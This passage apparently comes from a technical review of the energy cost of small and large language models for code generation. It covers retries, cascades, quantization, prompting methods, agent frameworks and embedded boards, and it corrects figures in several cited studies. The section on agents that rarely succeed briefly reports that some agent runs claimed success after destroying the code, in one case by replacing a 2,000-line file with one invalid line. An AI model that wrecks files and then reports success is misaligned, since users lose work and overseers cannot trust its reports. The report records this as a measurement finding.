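This example combines the per-token figures above with made-up token counts and success rates. The hosted model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt at 5 J each and solves 70% of tasks, so it uses 50 kJ per attempt and 71 kJ per solved task. The local 30B-A3B model writes 20,000 tokens per attempt at 0.8 J each, so it uses 16 kJ per attempt. It would match the hosted model's energy per solved task if it solved 22% of tasks. At a 40% success rate, it would use 40 kJ per solved task.

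The dense 27B model, at 7 J per token, would use 140 kJ to write the same 20,000 tokens, so it could not match 71 kJ per solved task even if every attempt succeeded. If it needed only 5,000 tokens, it would use 35 kJ per attempt and break even at a 49% success rate. Long reasoning like VibeThinker-3B's can therefore cancel the energy advantage of a small model.

### Where the formula fails

A single success rate hides differences between tasks, which can make the energy per solved task look too low. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving half its tasks on each attempt and a 10% chance of solving the other half. The average is 50%, which suggests two attempts per solved task. But a user who retries until every task is solved needs an average of 1.1 attempts per task for the first half and 10 for the second, or 5.6 overall. If any task has no chance of success, the retries never end and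 energy use grows without limit. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when many tasks have a very small chance of success, the share still unsolved falls as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than one average probability would predict.

Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to fail in the same way. In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 180B model from August 2026 with 6B active parameters, up to ten quick tries at each of 225 programming exercises, with the test output provided after each failure. The successive tries solved 90, 83, 23, 2, 4, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0 exercises. If every try had the same 40% chance of success as the first, one or two exercises would have remained unsolved, but 20 did.

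The first three rounds took 412 tries and solved 196 exercises, or about two tries per solved exercise. The other seven rounds took 161 tries and solved 9, or about 18 tries per solved exercise. A user could therefore save energy by stopping early or changing the method. When Hudes switched the same model to its reasoning mode after four quick tries, the model solved 215 to 222 exercises, depending on the run and on whether it kept the earlier conversation. However, reasoning takes more tokens per try, and Hudes measured time, not energy.

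Imperfect checkers cause a different problem. Let f be the probability that a wrong program passes the check. The share of accepted programs that are correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f} .$$

With f at 5%, 99% of accepted programs are correct for a model that succeeds 80% of the time. This falls to 83% for a model that succeeds 20% of the time, because it generates many more wrong programs that the check must catch. The energy per correct program is still E/p, but one accepted program in six is now faulty, and retrying can't remove the faults because the process stops at the first accepted program. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a penalty to each wrong program that is accepted and derives an optimal number of attempts, beyond which more attempts do more harm than good. This penalty can be high for software that controls a machine, so a weaker model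 needs better tests than a stronger one.

### Trying the small model first

A user can divide tasks between a small and a large model. A router predicts which model a task needs and sends it there. A cascade gives every task to the small model first and passes it to the large one only if the small one fails. Code suits cascades well because running the program directly checks the result. *Doing More with Less* (2025) describes EcoAssistant, a 2023 system that worked this way but also used GPT-4 to judge the results.

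With one small attempt followed, if necessary, by one large attempt, the expected energy per task is

$$E_S + (1-p_S)\,E_L ,$$

which is less than E_L alone when E_S/E_L < p_S. This is stricter than the earlier break-even condition unless the large model never fails. In the illustration above, the 30B-A3B model uses 32% of the hosted model's energy per attempt, so a cascade saves energy if the small model solves more than 32% of the tasks. At 40%, the saving is only 8%, but the user also gets the large model's accuracy on the rest.

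Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified. They recorded one run per task with GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30B-A3B model from January 2026, and one with GLM-4.7, a 355B model from December 2025 with 32B active parameters. From the 466 tasks with complete records for both, they calculated what a cascade would have done:

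| | Large model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GPU-hours, all tasks | 2,585 | 2,160 |
| GPU-hours, easy tasks | 821 | 546 |
| Average time per task | 41.6 min | 84.5 min |

The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours overall and 33.5% fewer on easy tasks. A simulated router that knew each task's difficulty in advance saved 17.9%, only slightly more than the cascade's 16.4%.

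GPU-hours only approximate energy use, because a GPU's power draw varies with its load. Zhou and colleagues also counted each task's GPU-hours as if the task had its GPUs to itself, although up to 30 tasks ran at once.

The more serious problem is that the simulated cascade relied on the benchmark's own hidden tests, which a real user would not have. It passed a task to the large model whenever the small model's fix failed those tests. In the best result, the tests mostly determined which tasks went to the large model. The time limit added nothing there because it was 120 minutes, the limit that already applied to every run, although Zhou and colleagues credit it with separating easy tasks from hard ones. With weaker tests, the cascade would accept some of the small model's wrong fixes and be less accurate.

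The small model solved 62% of easy tasks, 36% of medium ones and 2% of hard ones, or about 43% overall. If the large model uses about the same energy per attempt on every task, the formula implies that an attempt by the small model used roughly 27% as much. Trying the small model first would then save energy on easy tasks. On hard tasks it almost always fails, so the cascade would use about 25% more energy than the large model alone.

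The most accurate model is also not necessarily the best one to try first. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.2% of tasks, the most of any model below 40B in the study, but Zhou and colleagues did not choose it because it took many more steps and so cost more per attempt.

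## Energy measured on workstations and servers

Estimates of energy per token are calculated from hardware ratings and assumed speeds. Measurements provide a check on those estimates. They also show how many tokens a model writes for a given task and how often the result works, which formulas can't predict.

### What the meters record

On machines with NVIDIA graphics cards, researchers usually read the card's power draw from its driver at short intervals, multiply each reading by the length of the interval, and add up the results. Intel processors keep a running count of the energy they use, which software can also read. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) puts the error of such software readings at 10 to 15%, so small differences between two machines mean little. Comparing two models on the same machine is safer, since much of the error is probably the same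 for both.

The readings leave out power-supply losses, fans and disks, data-center cooling, and the energy used to make the hardware. Some also leave out the CPU. Alizadeh, Belchev and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Energy and Accuracy of LLMs in Software Development*, lacked permission to read CPU energy on their server, so their server results cover only the GPU. On their laptop, the CPU accounted for about 16% of the total, even though every model fit in the GPU's memory.

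### Size and answer length

Alizadeh and colleagues tested 18 models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.3B to 20B parameters, at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision on an NVIDIA A100 server GPU. They also ran the smaller quantized versions on a laptop with an RTX 3070. For each of the 164 HumanEval problems, a model had to write the function, fix a bug in it, document it and write tests for it.

Dividing the GPU energy for writing the functions by the number of functions that passed gives the energy per solved task. These are the A100 results for seven of the models:

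| Model | Solved, 16 bits | Energy per solved task, 16 bits | Solved, 4 bits | Energy per solved task, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 7% | 3,021 J | 4% | 3,534 J |
| Granite Code 3B | 45% | 331 J | 41% | 226 J |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 60% | 407 J | 50% | 327 J |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 434 J | 54% | 263 J |
| Phi-3 14B | 64% | 806 J | 48% | 622 J |
| StarCoder2 15B | 63% | 1,072 J | 60% | 593 J |
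| Granite Code 20B | 62% | 1,020 J | 59% | 590 J |

At 16 bits, Phi-3 3.8B solved 98 problems and Phi-3 14B solved 105, but the larger model used twice as much energy per solved problem. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the smallest model, used the least energy per token, but it failed so often that it used the most energy per solved problem, about seven times as much as Phi-3 3.8B.

Its score may be unfairly low because every model received the same prompt format, which Alizadeh and colleagues warn may have reduced some models' accuracy. The 6.7B model of the same family scored 52% in their study, but 73% when Liang and colleagues tested it on the stricter HumanEval+.

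Across all 54 combinations of model and precision, parameter count had no significant correlation with accuracy. The sample mixes model families with very different training, so extra parameters may still improve accuracy. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose from 7% at 1.3B parameters to 52% at 6.7B, though CodeLlama's fell from 42% at 7B to 36% at 13B.

Energy use depended as much on the task as on the model. On average, the 164 problems took 13.5 watt-hours for writing functions, 19.1 for documentation, 29.7 for repairs and 37.9 for tests. Each model's energy per token hardly changed between tasks, so the difference comes almost entirely from the length of the answers. Longer answers can also make a 7B model use more energy than a 20B model. At 16 bits, Gemma 7B used 39.2 watt-hours to write the functions, compared with 28.6 for Granite Code 20B.

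The worst case was CodeGemma 7B, which used 130 watt-hours to generate tests at 16-bit precision. Only 8% of its tests were correct, so it used 36 kJ per correct test. CodeLlama 7B at 4-bit precision used 14.8 watt-hours, and 85% of its tests were correct, which works out to 0.4 kJ per correct test. A test counted as correct if the reference solution passed it, so even a test that checks almost nothing could count.

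To score documentation, Alizadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the function from the description alone, then ran the resulting code. This tests the description better than counting shared words does, although GPT-4o-mini could succeed with a poor description if its training data included the HumanEval problems. Gemma 7B at 4 bits scored highest, at 77%, and used 22.6 watt-hours, while Gemma 2B at 16 bits scored 70% and used 8.5 watt-hours.

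### Measured savings from quantization

Going from 16 to 4 bits cuts the data read per token to about a quarter, but on the A100 the 4-bit models generated only 1.6 to 1.9 times as many tokens per joule as the 16-bit versions. Going to 8 bits changed accuracy at writing functions by less than five points in every case, and sometimes raised it. Going to 4 bits had a less predictable effect, with Llama 3 8B losing about one point and Phi-3 14B losing 16.

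Quantization can also change the length of a model's answers. CodeLlama 13B used 26.7 watt-hours to repair bugs at 4 bits and 19.5 at 8 bits. It used less energy per token at 4 bits, but its answers were about 70% longer. The 4-bit version used more energy than the 8-bit version in 7 of 72 such comparisons.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a larger saving with Qwen3 and Gemma models on newer hardware, NVIDIA's B200 server GPU and Apple's M4 Max desktop chip. Going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Part of the difference is probably because the B200 can calculate directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers, while software for the A100 has to convert them first.

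On questions about knowledge and reasoning, not code, accuracy fell by about 2.5 points with each halving of the bits per parameter. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore advise running a larger model at 4 bits rather than a smaller one at 16. Their example gives this advice little support, because the two models scored almost the same and needed about the same memory. On a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits (7 GB of parameters) scored 49.0%, and Qwen3-4B at 16 bits (8 GB) scored 48.5%.

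### Prompting methods

Users can change the energy of an answer without touching the model, simply by asking differently. Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues compared six ways of prompting on HumanEval+ and part of MBPP+:

- Direct prompting asks for the code and nothing else.
- Chain-of-thought asks the model to reason step by step first.
- Program-of-thought also checks the syntax of the code before the final answer.
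- ReAct alternates between reasoning and syntax checks.
- Self-consistency generates five chain-of-thought answers and picks the most common one.
- Least-to-most splits the problem into parts and solves them in turn.

The averages below cover eight models from 7B to 34B on an A100 machine. Al Mamun and colleagues left out their three smallest models, two because they rarely produced output in the required format and one because it wrote far more tokens than the rest. The last column is the energy per attempt divided by the success rate.

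| Method | Pass@1 | Tokens | Energy per attempt | Energy per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 61.8% | 878 | 1.2 kJ | 2.0 kJ |
| Chain-of-thought | 63.9% | 707 | 1.3 kJ | 2.1 kJ |
| Program-of-thought | 59.3% | 1,858 | 3.4 kJ | 5.7 kJ |
| ReAct | 59.6% | 5,889 | 5.1 kJ | 8.5 kJ |
| Self-consistency | 65.8% | 3,530 | 6.5 kJ | 9.9 kJ |
| Least-to-most | 57.9% | 5,006 | 6.0 kJ | 10.4 kJ |

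Chain-of-thought improves on direct prompting with little extra energy. It solved about two more problems in every hundred, at roughly 5 kJ for each extra solution. Self-consistency solved about two more per hundred than chain-of-thought, but at some 290 kJ for each extra solution. This second gain is doubtful, because when Al Mamun and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second machine, self-consistency scored 63.7% and plain chain-of-thought 64.1%.

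Voting works better for questions with short answers than for code, because two correct programs seldom match word for word. When all five programs differed, the procedure took the first complete one, so generating the other four brought no benefit.

ReAct and program-of-thought performed poorly, but both had access only to a syntax check and not to tests, so they could not find out whether the program did the right thing. The experiment did not measure the value of a loop that runs real tests, which gives the model new information on every round.

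The second machine also used 2.1 times as much energy for the same work with chain-of-thought prompts. Its L40S card has a higher power limit than the A100 and only about half the memory bandwidth. Yet its emissions were 78% lower because it was in Ontario, where electricity comes largely from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, while the A100 machine was in Alberta. Differences in CO₂ emissions between models can therefore depend more on the local electricity supply than on the models.

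### The cost of long reasoning

Qwen3 1.7B, a reasoning model from 2025, was among the models that Al Mamun and colleagues set aside. It averaged 2,690 tokens per problem with direct prompting. On HumanEval+ it caused higher emissions than every other model on the same machine except Gemma 3 27B. It outscored the 34B CodeLlama of 2023, so the reasoning had some benefit, but the model's small size saved no energy.

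Reasoning can also make larger small models much slower. On one prompt, Qwen3.8-27B took 21 minutes with reasoning switched on and 137 seconds with it off. These figures are times, but time is a fair proxy for energy on a single machine. In the data from Al Mamun and colleagues, the correlation between the two was about 0.9. At a steady power draw, the run with reasoning would have used about nine times as much energy as the run without it.

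By the break-even rule, a ninefold increase in energy use avoids raising the energy per solved task only if the success rate also rises at least ninefold. That is impossible for any task the model already solves more than about 11% of the time without reasoning. For such tasks, reasoning improves accuracy but uses more energy per solved task.

### The same model on a desk and in a data center

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran more than 20 models on eight accelerators, with about a million queries. Roughly half of the queries were messages sent to ChatGPT, nearly half were reasoning questions, and the rest came from two sets of exam questions. The results therefore concern general chat and reasoning, and only partly code. They count a model as "local" if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, so they include GPT-OSS-120B, whose total size is well above the 40B limit for small models.

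The study's best-known figure is that local models can handle 88.7% of the queries. A query counts toward this figure if at least one of the local models answers it correctly, so the measure is similar to pass@k with a large k. To reach 88.7%, a user would need a router that always picks the right model. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.4% of the queries correctly, and Qwen3-4B answered 49.6%.

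"Intelligence per watt" is accuracy divided by average power. It ignores how long an answer takes, so a slow chip can look efficient while using more energy. On a set of command-line tasks with the large model MiniMax-M2.5, the M4 Max scored 3.7 times as high on this measure as a server with eight H100 GPUs, but used 2.9 times as much energy per task. The server's listed time of two seconds per task is hard to believe for multi-step work, so the absolute energy figures in this comparison are doubtful. Accuracy per joule, which the study also reports, is a better guide to electricity costs.

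When both chips ran the same Qwen3 model and handled one request at a time, the B200 achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule, depending on the model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that local chips are at least 1.4 times less efficient.

That conclusion depends on a questionable power reading. Dividing the published accuracies by the published accuracy-per-watt scores gives a draw of about 350 W for the M4 Max and 250 W for the B200. But the study gives 145 W as the lowest power among its main accelerators, which can only refer to the M4 Max, because all the others are rated at 295 W or more. If the M4 Max drew 145 W, it would beat the B200 on accuracy per watt, and the two would use about the same energy per query with Qwen3-8B. It is therefore unclear which chip is more efficient for single requests.

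With batching, a data center server uses less than a sixth of the energy per query that a desktop does, even after adding 70% for the rest of the data center. On the B200, Qwen3-8B used 6.4 kJ per query when it handled queries one at a time and 0.55 kJ in batches of 64. The figures for the M4 Max desktop imply about 15 kJ per query, or 6 kJ at the lower power.

GPT-OSS-120B gained even more from batching, almost 20-fold, compared with 11- to 12-fold for two dense Qwen3 models. This contradicts the rough calculation that batching should help mixture-of-experts models less. One possible reason is that, with so few active parameters, a single request leaves a B200 idle most of the time while software runs, and batching uses that idle time.

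Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day's traffic of 80 million queries. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time sent easier queries to four small models on M4 Max machines and the rest to Qwen3-235B-A22B on a server. This setup used 64% less energy than sending every query to the 235B model in batches of 16. The researchers attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models, not to local hardware. Running the small models in large batches in a data center would probably save even more energy.

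Large providers' own figures are much coarser. In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 J, including host computers, idle capacity and cooling. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining the calculation. Neither figure is specific to code, and a coding agent may send dozens of long requests for one task.

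### Agents that rarely succeed

Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan (2025), in *SWEnergy*, measured whole agent runs on a workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. They paired four agent frameworks with two general models from 2025, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B, and gave each pairing 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, three times over. A run could last up to 30 minutes. The energies are averages per run for the processor and GPU together:

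| Framework | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 23.1 kJ | 23.3 kJ | none |
| Mini SWE Agent | 23.4 kJ | 54.1 kJ | none |
| SWE-Agent | 34.8 kJ | 44.9 kJ | none |
| AutoCodeRover | 216.2 kJ | 208.4 kJ | 4% with Qwen3 1.7B, none with Gemma 3 4B |

Only AutoCodeRover with Qwen3 1.7B solved anything, on average 2 of the 50 issues. Its energy per solved issue was

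$$\frac{50 \times 208.4 \text{ kJ}}{2} = 5{,}210 \text{ kJ} \approx 1.4 \text{ kWh}.$$

The number of issues solved varied from one to three between repetitions, so the true energy per solved issue could easily be half or twice the estimate. Tripathy and colleagues also subtracted the 54 W that the machine drew when idle. Including it adds 78 kJ for an average run of 24 minutes and raises the total to about 2 kWh per solved issue. The other seven pairings solved no issues, so their energy per solved issue cannot be calculated.

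Because the 1.7B model solved so few of these issues, an agent that solved 60% of them could use 15 times as much energy per run, about 3,100 kJ, and still match its energy use per solved issue.

The logs show that AutoCodeRover, which moves through fixed stages, often used energy repeatedly submitting the same failing script after the model supplied a faulty input for the next stage. OpenHands often got stuck in broad searches that returned too much text for the model's context. Many runs of Mini SWE Agent ended early because the prompt exceeded the token limit. In others, the agent reported success after destroying the code, in one case by replacing a 2,000-line file with a single invalid line. A low energy figure for an agent is therefore meaningful only alongside its success rate.

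Token counts were also a misleading guide to energy use. With the 1.7B model, Mini SWE Agent processed 1.9 million tokens per run and AutoCodeRover 0.46 million, yet AutoCodeRover used almost four times as much energy. These totals combine tokens the model read with tokens it wrote, and writing a token takes far more energy than reading one. For OpenHands with the 1.7B model, the GPU accounted for less than a quarter of the energy, so measuring only the GPU would have missed most of it.

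Tripathy and colleagues conclude that the framework is the main driver of energy use and that present frameworks don't suit small models. The first conclusion holds for these two models, but the second is too broad because neither model had special training for this work. The specially trained 4B models of Olmedo and of Han and colleagues did far better on SWE-bench Verified.

### Several agents on one task

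Some developers divide a task among several copies of a model, each with its own role. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, October 2026) compared a plain request with designs using one, two or four agents. It tested five models of 4B to 7B parameters on three machines and the 20B GPT-OSS on one, in 1,840 runs. The tasks were writing functions, finding design flaws in Java code, detecting security vulnerabilities, extracting templates from log messages, and spotting abnormal log sessions.

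On average, the four-agent design used 6.36 times as much energy as a plain request and took 6.07 times as long. In the worst combination of task and machine, it was 160 times slower. The choice of model also significantly affected energy use on every task.

The extra energy bought little. The plain request had the highest average score on four of the five tasks:

| Task and measure | Plain request | Four agents |
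|---|---|---|
| Writing functions, pass@1 | 96.8% | between 94.2% and 96.8% |
| Extracting log templates, exact match | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities, F1 | 49.7% | 55.4% |

Of the 66 configurations that offered the best available trade-offs between accuracy and cost, 36 were plain requests and only one used four agents.

Vulnerability detection was a weak exception, because the difference between four agents and a plain request was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Both designs also scored below the 67% F1 that labelling every function "vulnerable" would give, since half of the functions in the test set were vulnerable.

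The scores for writing functions are too high to tell the designs apart. Gemma 3 4B averaged 99.8% on HumanEval, whereas Qwen3.6-27B, a much stronger model, passed 91.5% of the stricter HumanEval+ in tests by Liang and colleagues. With stricter tests, a second or third agent might have been able to raise the score by catching mistakes.

These agents also differ from coding agents that work on repositories. For writing functions, the four roles were an analyst, a programmer, a moderator and a review board, and none was assigned to run the program. They exchanged text generated by the same model, so a reviewer was likely to miss the same kinds of errors as the programmer. The context limit of 4,096 tokens may also have worsened results in longer conversations.

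For extracting log templates, a better prompt improved accuracy far more than extra agents did. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy from 3.4% to 54.3%, with no significant change in energy. For writing functions, however, the examples lowered the average pass rate from 97.3% to 92.7%.

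## Energy and speed measured on embedded computers

Workstations and servers can draw hundreds of watts while a model generates text. A drone, a mobile robot or a controller in a sealed cabinet may have only 5 to 60 watts to spare, and its computer usually runs other tasks too. The cheapest option in this range is a single-board computer such as the Raspberry Pi 5, which runs language models on its ordinary processor (CPU). NVIDIA's Jetson boards also have a small GPU, and the Pi 5 accepts an add-on neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks.

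### Which models fit

*An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) tested 25 models quantized to 4 bits on boards that cost $55 to $130. On the older Raspberry Pi 4, models with 1B or more parameters usually generated fewer than 5 tokens per second. The Pi 5 generated 5 to 15 tokens per second with models of up to 1.5B and 2 to 5 with 3B models, and drew up to 10 W. The Orange Pi 5 Pro ran models of 3B to 7B at 1.5 to 5 tokens per second and drew up to 14 W.

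A model can need much more memory than its file size. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory. Qwen2.5 1.5B (2024) took up about 2 GB, twice the size of its 4-bit file, because the software kept a second copy for the GPU. OLMoE (2024), a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9B parameters, of which 1.3B are active, used all of the board's memory.

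OLMoE generated 22.9 tokens per second, against 33.4 for the dense Llama 3.2 1B (2024), and used 2.1 times as much energy per token. Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that the computing resources a model needs on such boards depend on its total parameters, not its active ones. That is true of memory, but their speed measurements don't support it, because Gemma 2 2B, a dense model with less than a third of OLMoE's total parameters, was slower than OLMoE at 15.4 tokens per second.

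### Conflicting figures for the Raspberry Pi 5

Two 2026 studies give very different energy figures for Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5. *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of boards, reports 27.9 J per token, while *ConfigSpec* (Li, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.28 J per token. The table also includes *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026), which used a slightly larger model. The speed and power values for *ConfigSpec* were calculated from its formulas and published results.

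| | Renney and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2 1.5B (2024) |
| Software, precision | Ollama, 4 bits | llama.cpp, 4 bits | llama.cpp, 4 bits |
| Energy counted | whole board | drafting only | whole board |
| Speed | 0.39 tokens/s | about 14 tokens/s | 8.1 tokens/s |
| Power | 11 W | about 8 W | 8.7 W |
| Energy per token | 27.9 J | 1.28 J | 1.16 J |

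Precision can't explain the gap, since all three used the same 4-bit format. The method of counting explains little of it. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, the Pi drafts tokens and a larger model in the cloud checks them. Five drafted tokens yield about 3.7 final ones, so 1.28 J per final token is 0.95 J per drafted token, which is even further from 28 J. (Another table in the same paper implies about 0.8 J per final token at these settings, so the 1.28 J may itself be too high.)

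Nearly all of the difference comes from speed. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (Islam, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pi 5 can read 17 GB per second from memory. The model's 4-bit file is 0.81 GB, so memory bandwidth limits the board to about 21 tokens per second. Renney and colleagues got 2% of that. Ollama alone does not explain the gap, because Nguyen and Nguyen used it on the same kind of board and got at least 5 tokens per second from models of this size. Something else in the set-up, perhaps memory swapping or overheating, probably slowed the board, so about 1 J per token is the better estimate.

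The study by Islam and colleagues has a unit error. Its power column, labelled in watts, gives about 0.002 for the Pi 5. The 1,000 exam questions took 4.06 seconds each and used 9.07 watt-hours in total, so

$$\frac{9.07 \text{ Wh}}{1{,}000 \times 4.06 \text{ s}} = 0.00223 \text{ Wh/s}, \qquad 0.00223 \times 3{,}600 = 8.0 \text{ W}.$$

The column is therefore in watt-hours per second, and the true power agrees with the other studies. The study also lists 492 to 579 tokens per second for Llama 3.2 1B on the Orin Nano's GPU, although the bandwidth limit for that GPU and model is about 126 tokens per second. The listed rates probably include prompt tokens.

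### Gains from a GPU or neural accelerator

Liao and colleagues put the same power meter in the supply line of a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Orin Nano. They ran Qwen2 1.5B on text and Qwen2-VL-2B, a related 2024 model that also accepts images, on text with a picture:

| | Pi 5, CPU | Pi 5, NPU | Orin Nano, CPU | Orin Nano, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per token, text only | 1.16 J | 0.43 J | 0.91 J | 0.59 J |
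| Energy per token, with picture | 1.96 J | 0.68 J | 1.21 J | 0.72 J |
| Tokens per second, with picture | 5.9 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 24.9 |
| Power, with picture | 9.2 W | 6.6 W | 13.0 W | 13.5 W |
| CPU load, with picture | 98% | 17% | 97% | 3% |

The NPU cut the Pi's energy per text token by 63% because it generated tokens faster and drew less power. However, each text-only request required about 8.5 J on the NPU before any tokens were generated, compared with 0.7 J on the Jetson's GPU. Each token then required 0.36 J on the NPU and 0.55 J on the GPU. The GPU therefore used less energy for answers of up to about 40 tokens, and the NPU used less for longer answers, which include most functions.

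The NPU's benefit is still uncertain. Liao and colleagues measured 22.3 tokens per second on text with the NPU and 8.1 on the CPU. They cite an earlier study by Le and Durmaz Incel that found the reverse for the same model, with 7.8 tokens per second on the NPU and 12.7 without it. The manufacturer's own figure is 9.45. Speed on such chips depends heavily on the software. At 6 W, 7.8 tokens per second takes 0.77 J per token, which is no better than the 0.69 J of a CPU that generates 12.7 tokens per second at 8.7 W.

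Renney and colleagues also tested a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B (2024). It wrote 8.7 tokens per second at 1.16 J per token on the Jetson's GPU, but only 2.1 tokens per second at 2.57 J per token on the Pi's NPU. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has the same architecture, ran three times as fast on that NPU, so the code model was probably poorly compiled for it. Their headline gain of up to 40-fold from accelerators is measured against the Pi's CPU, whose reported speed is implausibly low. The lowest-power device they tested, a matchbox-sized M5Stack module with its own NPU, drew about 1.4 W and wrote 2 to 3 tokens per second with the general-purpose 1.5B model.

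A GPU helps much more with processing a prompt than with generating text. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Islam and colleagues measured 35 J per multiple-choice question on the CPU and 6.2 J on the GPU, a 5.7-fold reduction on a task that requires almost no text generation. For generated text, the reduction in the table is only 1.5-fold. Text generation depends mainly on memory speed, and the Jetson's CPU and GPU share the same memory.

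### Delay, heat and other work

The Pi's CPU took 0.8 seconds to process a text prompt of about 125 tokens, and its NPU took 1.4 seconds. Adding a picture brought the prompt to about 1,300 tokens, and the delay was then 2.7 seconds on the Pi's CPU, 2.3 on its NPU and 0.7 on the Jetson's GPU. A coding agent's history can easily be ten times as long. At the same rate, the Pi's CPU would take almost half a minute to process it, and would repeat the work at every step unless the software saved earlier results.

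Renney and colleagues list a delay of 26.9 ms for the code model on the Pi's CPU, but the unit must be seconds, because the same board took over three seconds to generate each token.

Heat limits how long a board can run at full speed. In half-hour sessions with images, the Pi's CPU reached 83 to 85 °C despite its fan, and the heat made it lower its clock speed after 14 to 17 minutes. By the end, it generated 24% fewer tokens per second. The NPU stayed at about 54 °C and did not slow down, while the Jetson stayed below 65 °C. The room was at 20 °C, so a Pi in a hot cabinet would slow down sooner.

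The model and the machine's other software may also slow each other down. When Liao and colleagues loaded the Pi's CPU with another program, a model running on the CPU lost 45% of its speed and the other program lost 48%. With the model on the NPU, the losses were 12% and 5%. For a board that also reads sensors or plans movements, the smaller slowdown may matter more than the energy saved.

### Writing one function on battery power

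Suppose a robot with a 50 watt-hour battery (180 kJ) needs a 300-token function from a 1.5B model. The energy per token comes from the text measurements by Liao and colleagues. For the Jetson's speed, the example uses the 24.6 tokens per second that Alfarizy and colleagues measured with Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the Pi's CPU,

$$\frac{300}{8.1} \approx 37 \text{ s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{300 \times 1.16 \text{ J}}{180{,}000 \text{ J}} \approx 0.19\%.$$

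| | Time | Energy | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi 5 CPU, function only | 37 s | 0.35 kJ | 0.19% |
| Orin Nano GPU, function only | 12 s | 0.18 kJ | 0.10% |
| Pi 5 CPU, 5,000 reasoning tokens first | 11 min | 6.1 kJ | 3.4% |
| Orin Nano GPU, 5,000 reasoning tokens first | 3.6 min | 3.1 kJ | 1.7% |

An answer without reasoning uses negligible energy, and its delay may be acceptable. Reasoning increases both almost 18-fold, and two answers with reasoning in a row would probably overheat the Pi's CPU. The real figures would be slightly higher because text generation slows as the text grows. However, about 4 W of the Pi's 8.7 W is idle power, which the robot would use anyway if the board is always on.

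These figures are also per attempt. Hasan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B passed 44% of HumanEval. At that rate, generating a working function without reasoning would take about 0.8 kJ on the Pi, provided that the robot can test each attempt.

### What 60 watts buys

The Jetson Orin AGX has 64 GB of memory, draws up to 60 W and costs about $2,200. Arya and Simmhan ran models of up to 32.8B on it. Their published token rates include the prompt, and their tables label seconds as milliseconds. Dividing the 64 tokens each model wrote by the time it took gives the writing speed for a single request:

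| Model | Precision | Memory | Tokens per second | Time for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B (2023) | 16 bits | 6.2 GB | 17 | 17 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 16 bits | 16.4 GB | 10 | 30 s |
| Mistral Small 24B (2025) | 16 bits | 47.3 GB | 3.5 | 87 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B (2025) | 8 bits | 34.8 GB | 1.5 | 3.4 min |

The larger board can therefore run far more capable models, but slowly. The 32B reasoning model would take almost an hour to generate 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Better software would probably help, since the quantization tool in these tests slowed some models. Batching greatly increased total throughput, with Llama 3.1 8B generating about 206 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests.

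*EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports that, on the same type of board, the 7B model Gemma (2024) uses 210 J and takes 7.1 seconds per exam question. That is an average draw of about 30 W, or about 4 J per token at the listed 7.2 tokens per second.

Lowering the power does not always save energy. When Arya and Simmhan reduced the GPU's clock speed by 38%, power fell by about 28% and the work took 26% longer, which saved roughly 9% of the energy. A further cut in clock speed halved the original power but increased the total energy because the work took longer still. Slowing the memory to a fifth of its normal speed cut power by 52% and raised energy by 72%. The last two settings make sense for a machine whose supply can't deliver more watts, but they use more battery charge for the same work.

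### Sharing the work with a data center

A board with a network connection can leave part of the work to a larger model. In the speculative decoding that Li and colleagues studied, the board drafts K tokens per round for the cloud model to check. The cloud model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. If α is the average share of drafted tokens that it keeps, v the drafting speed, P the board's power and T the time for checking, then

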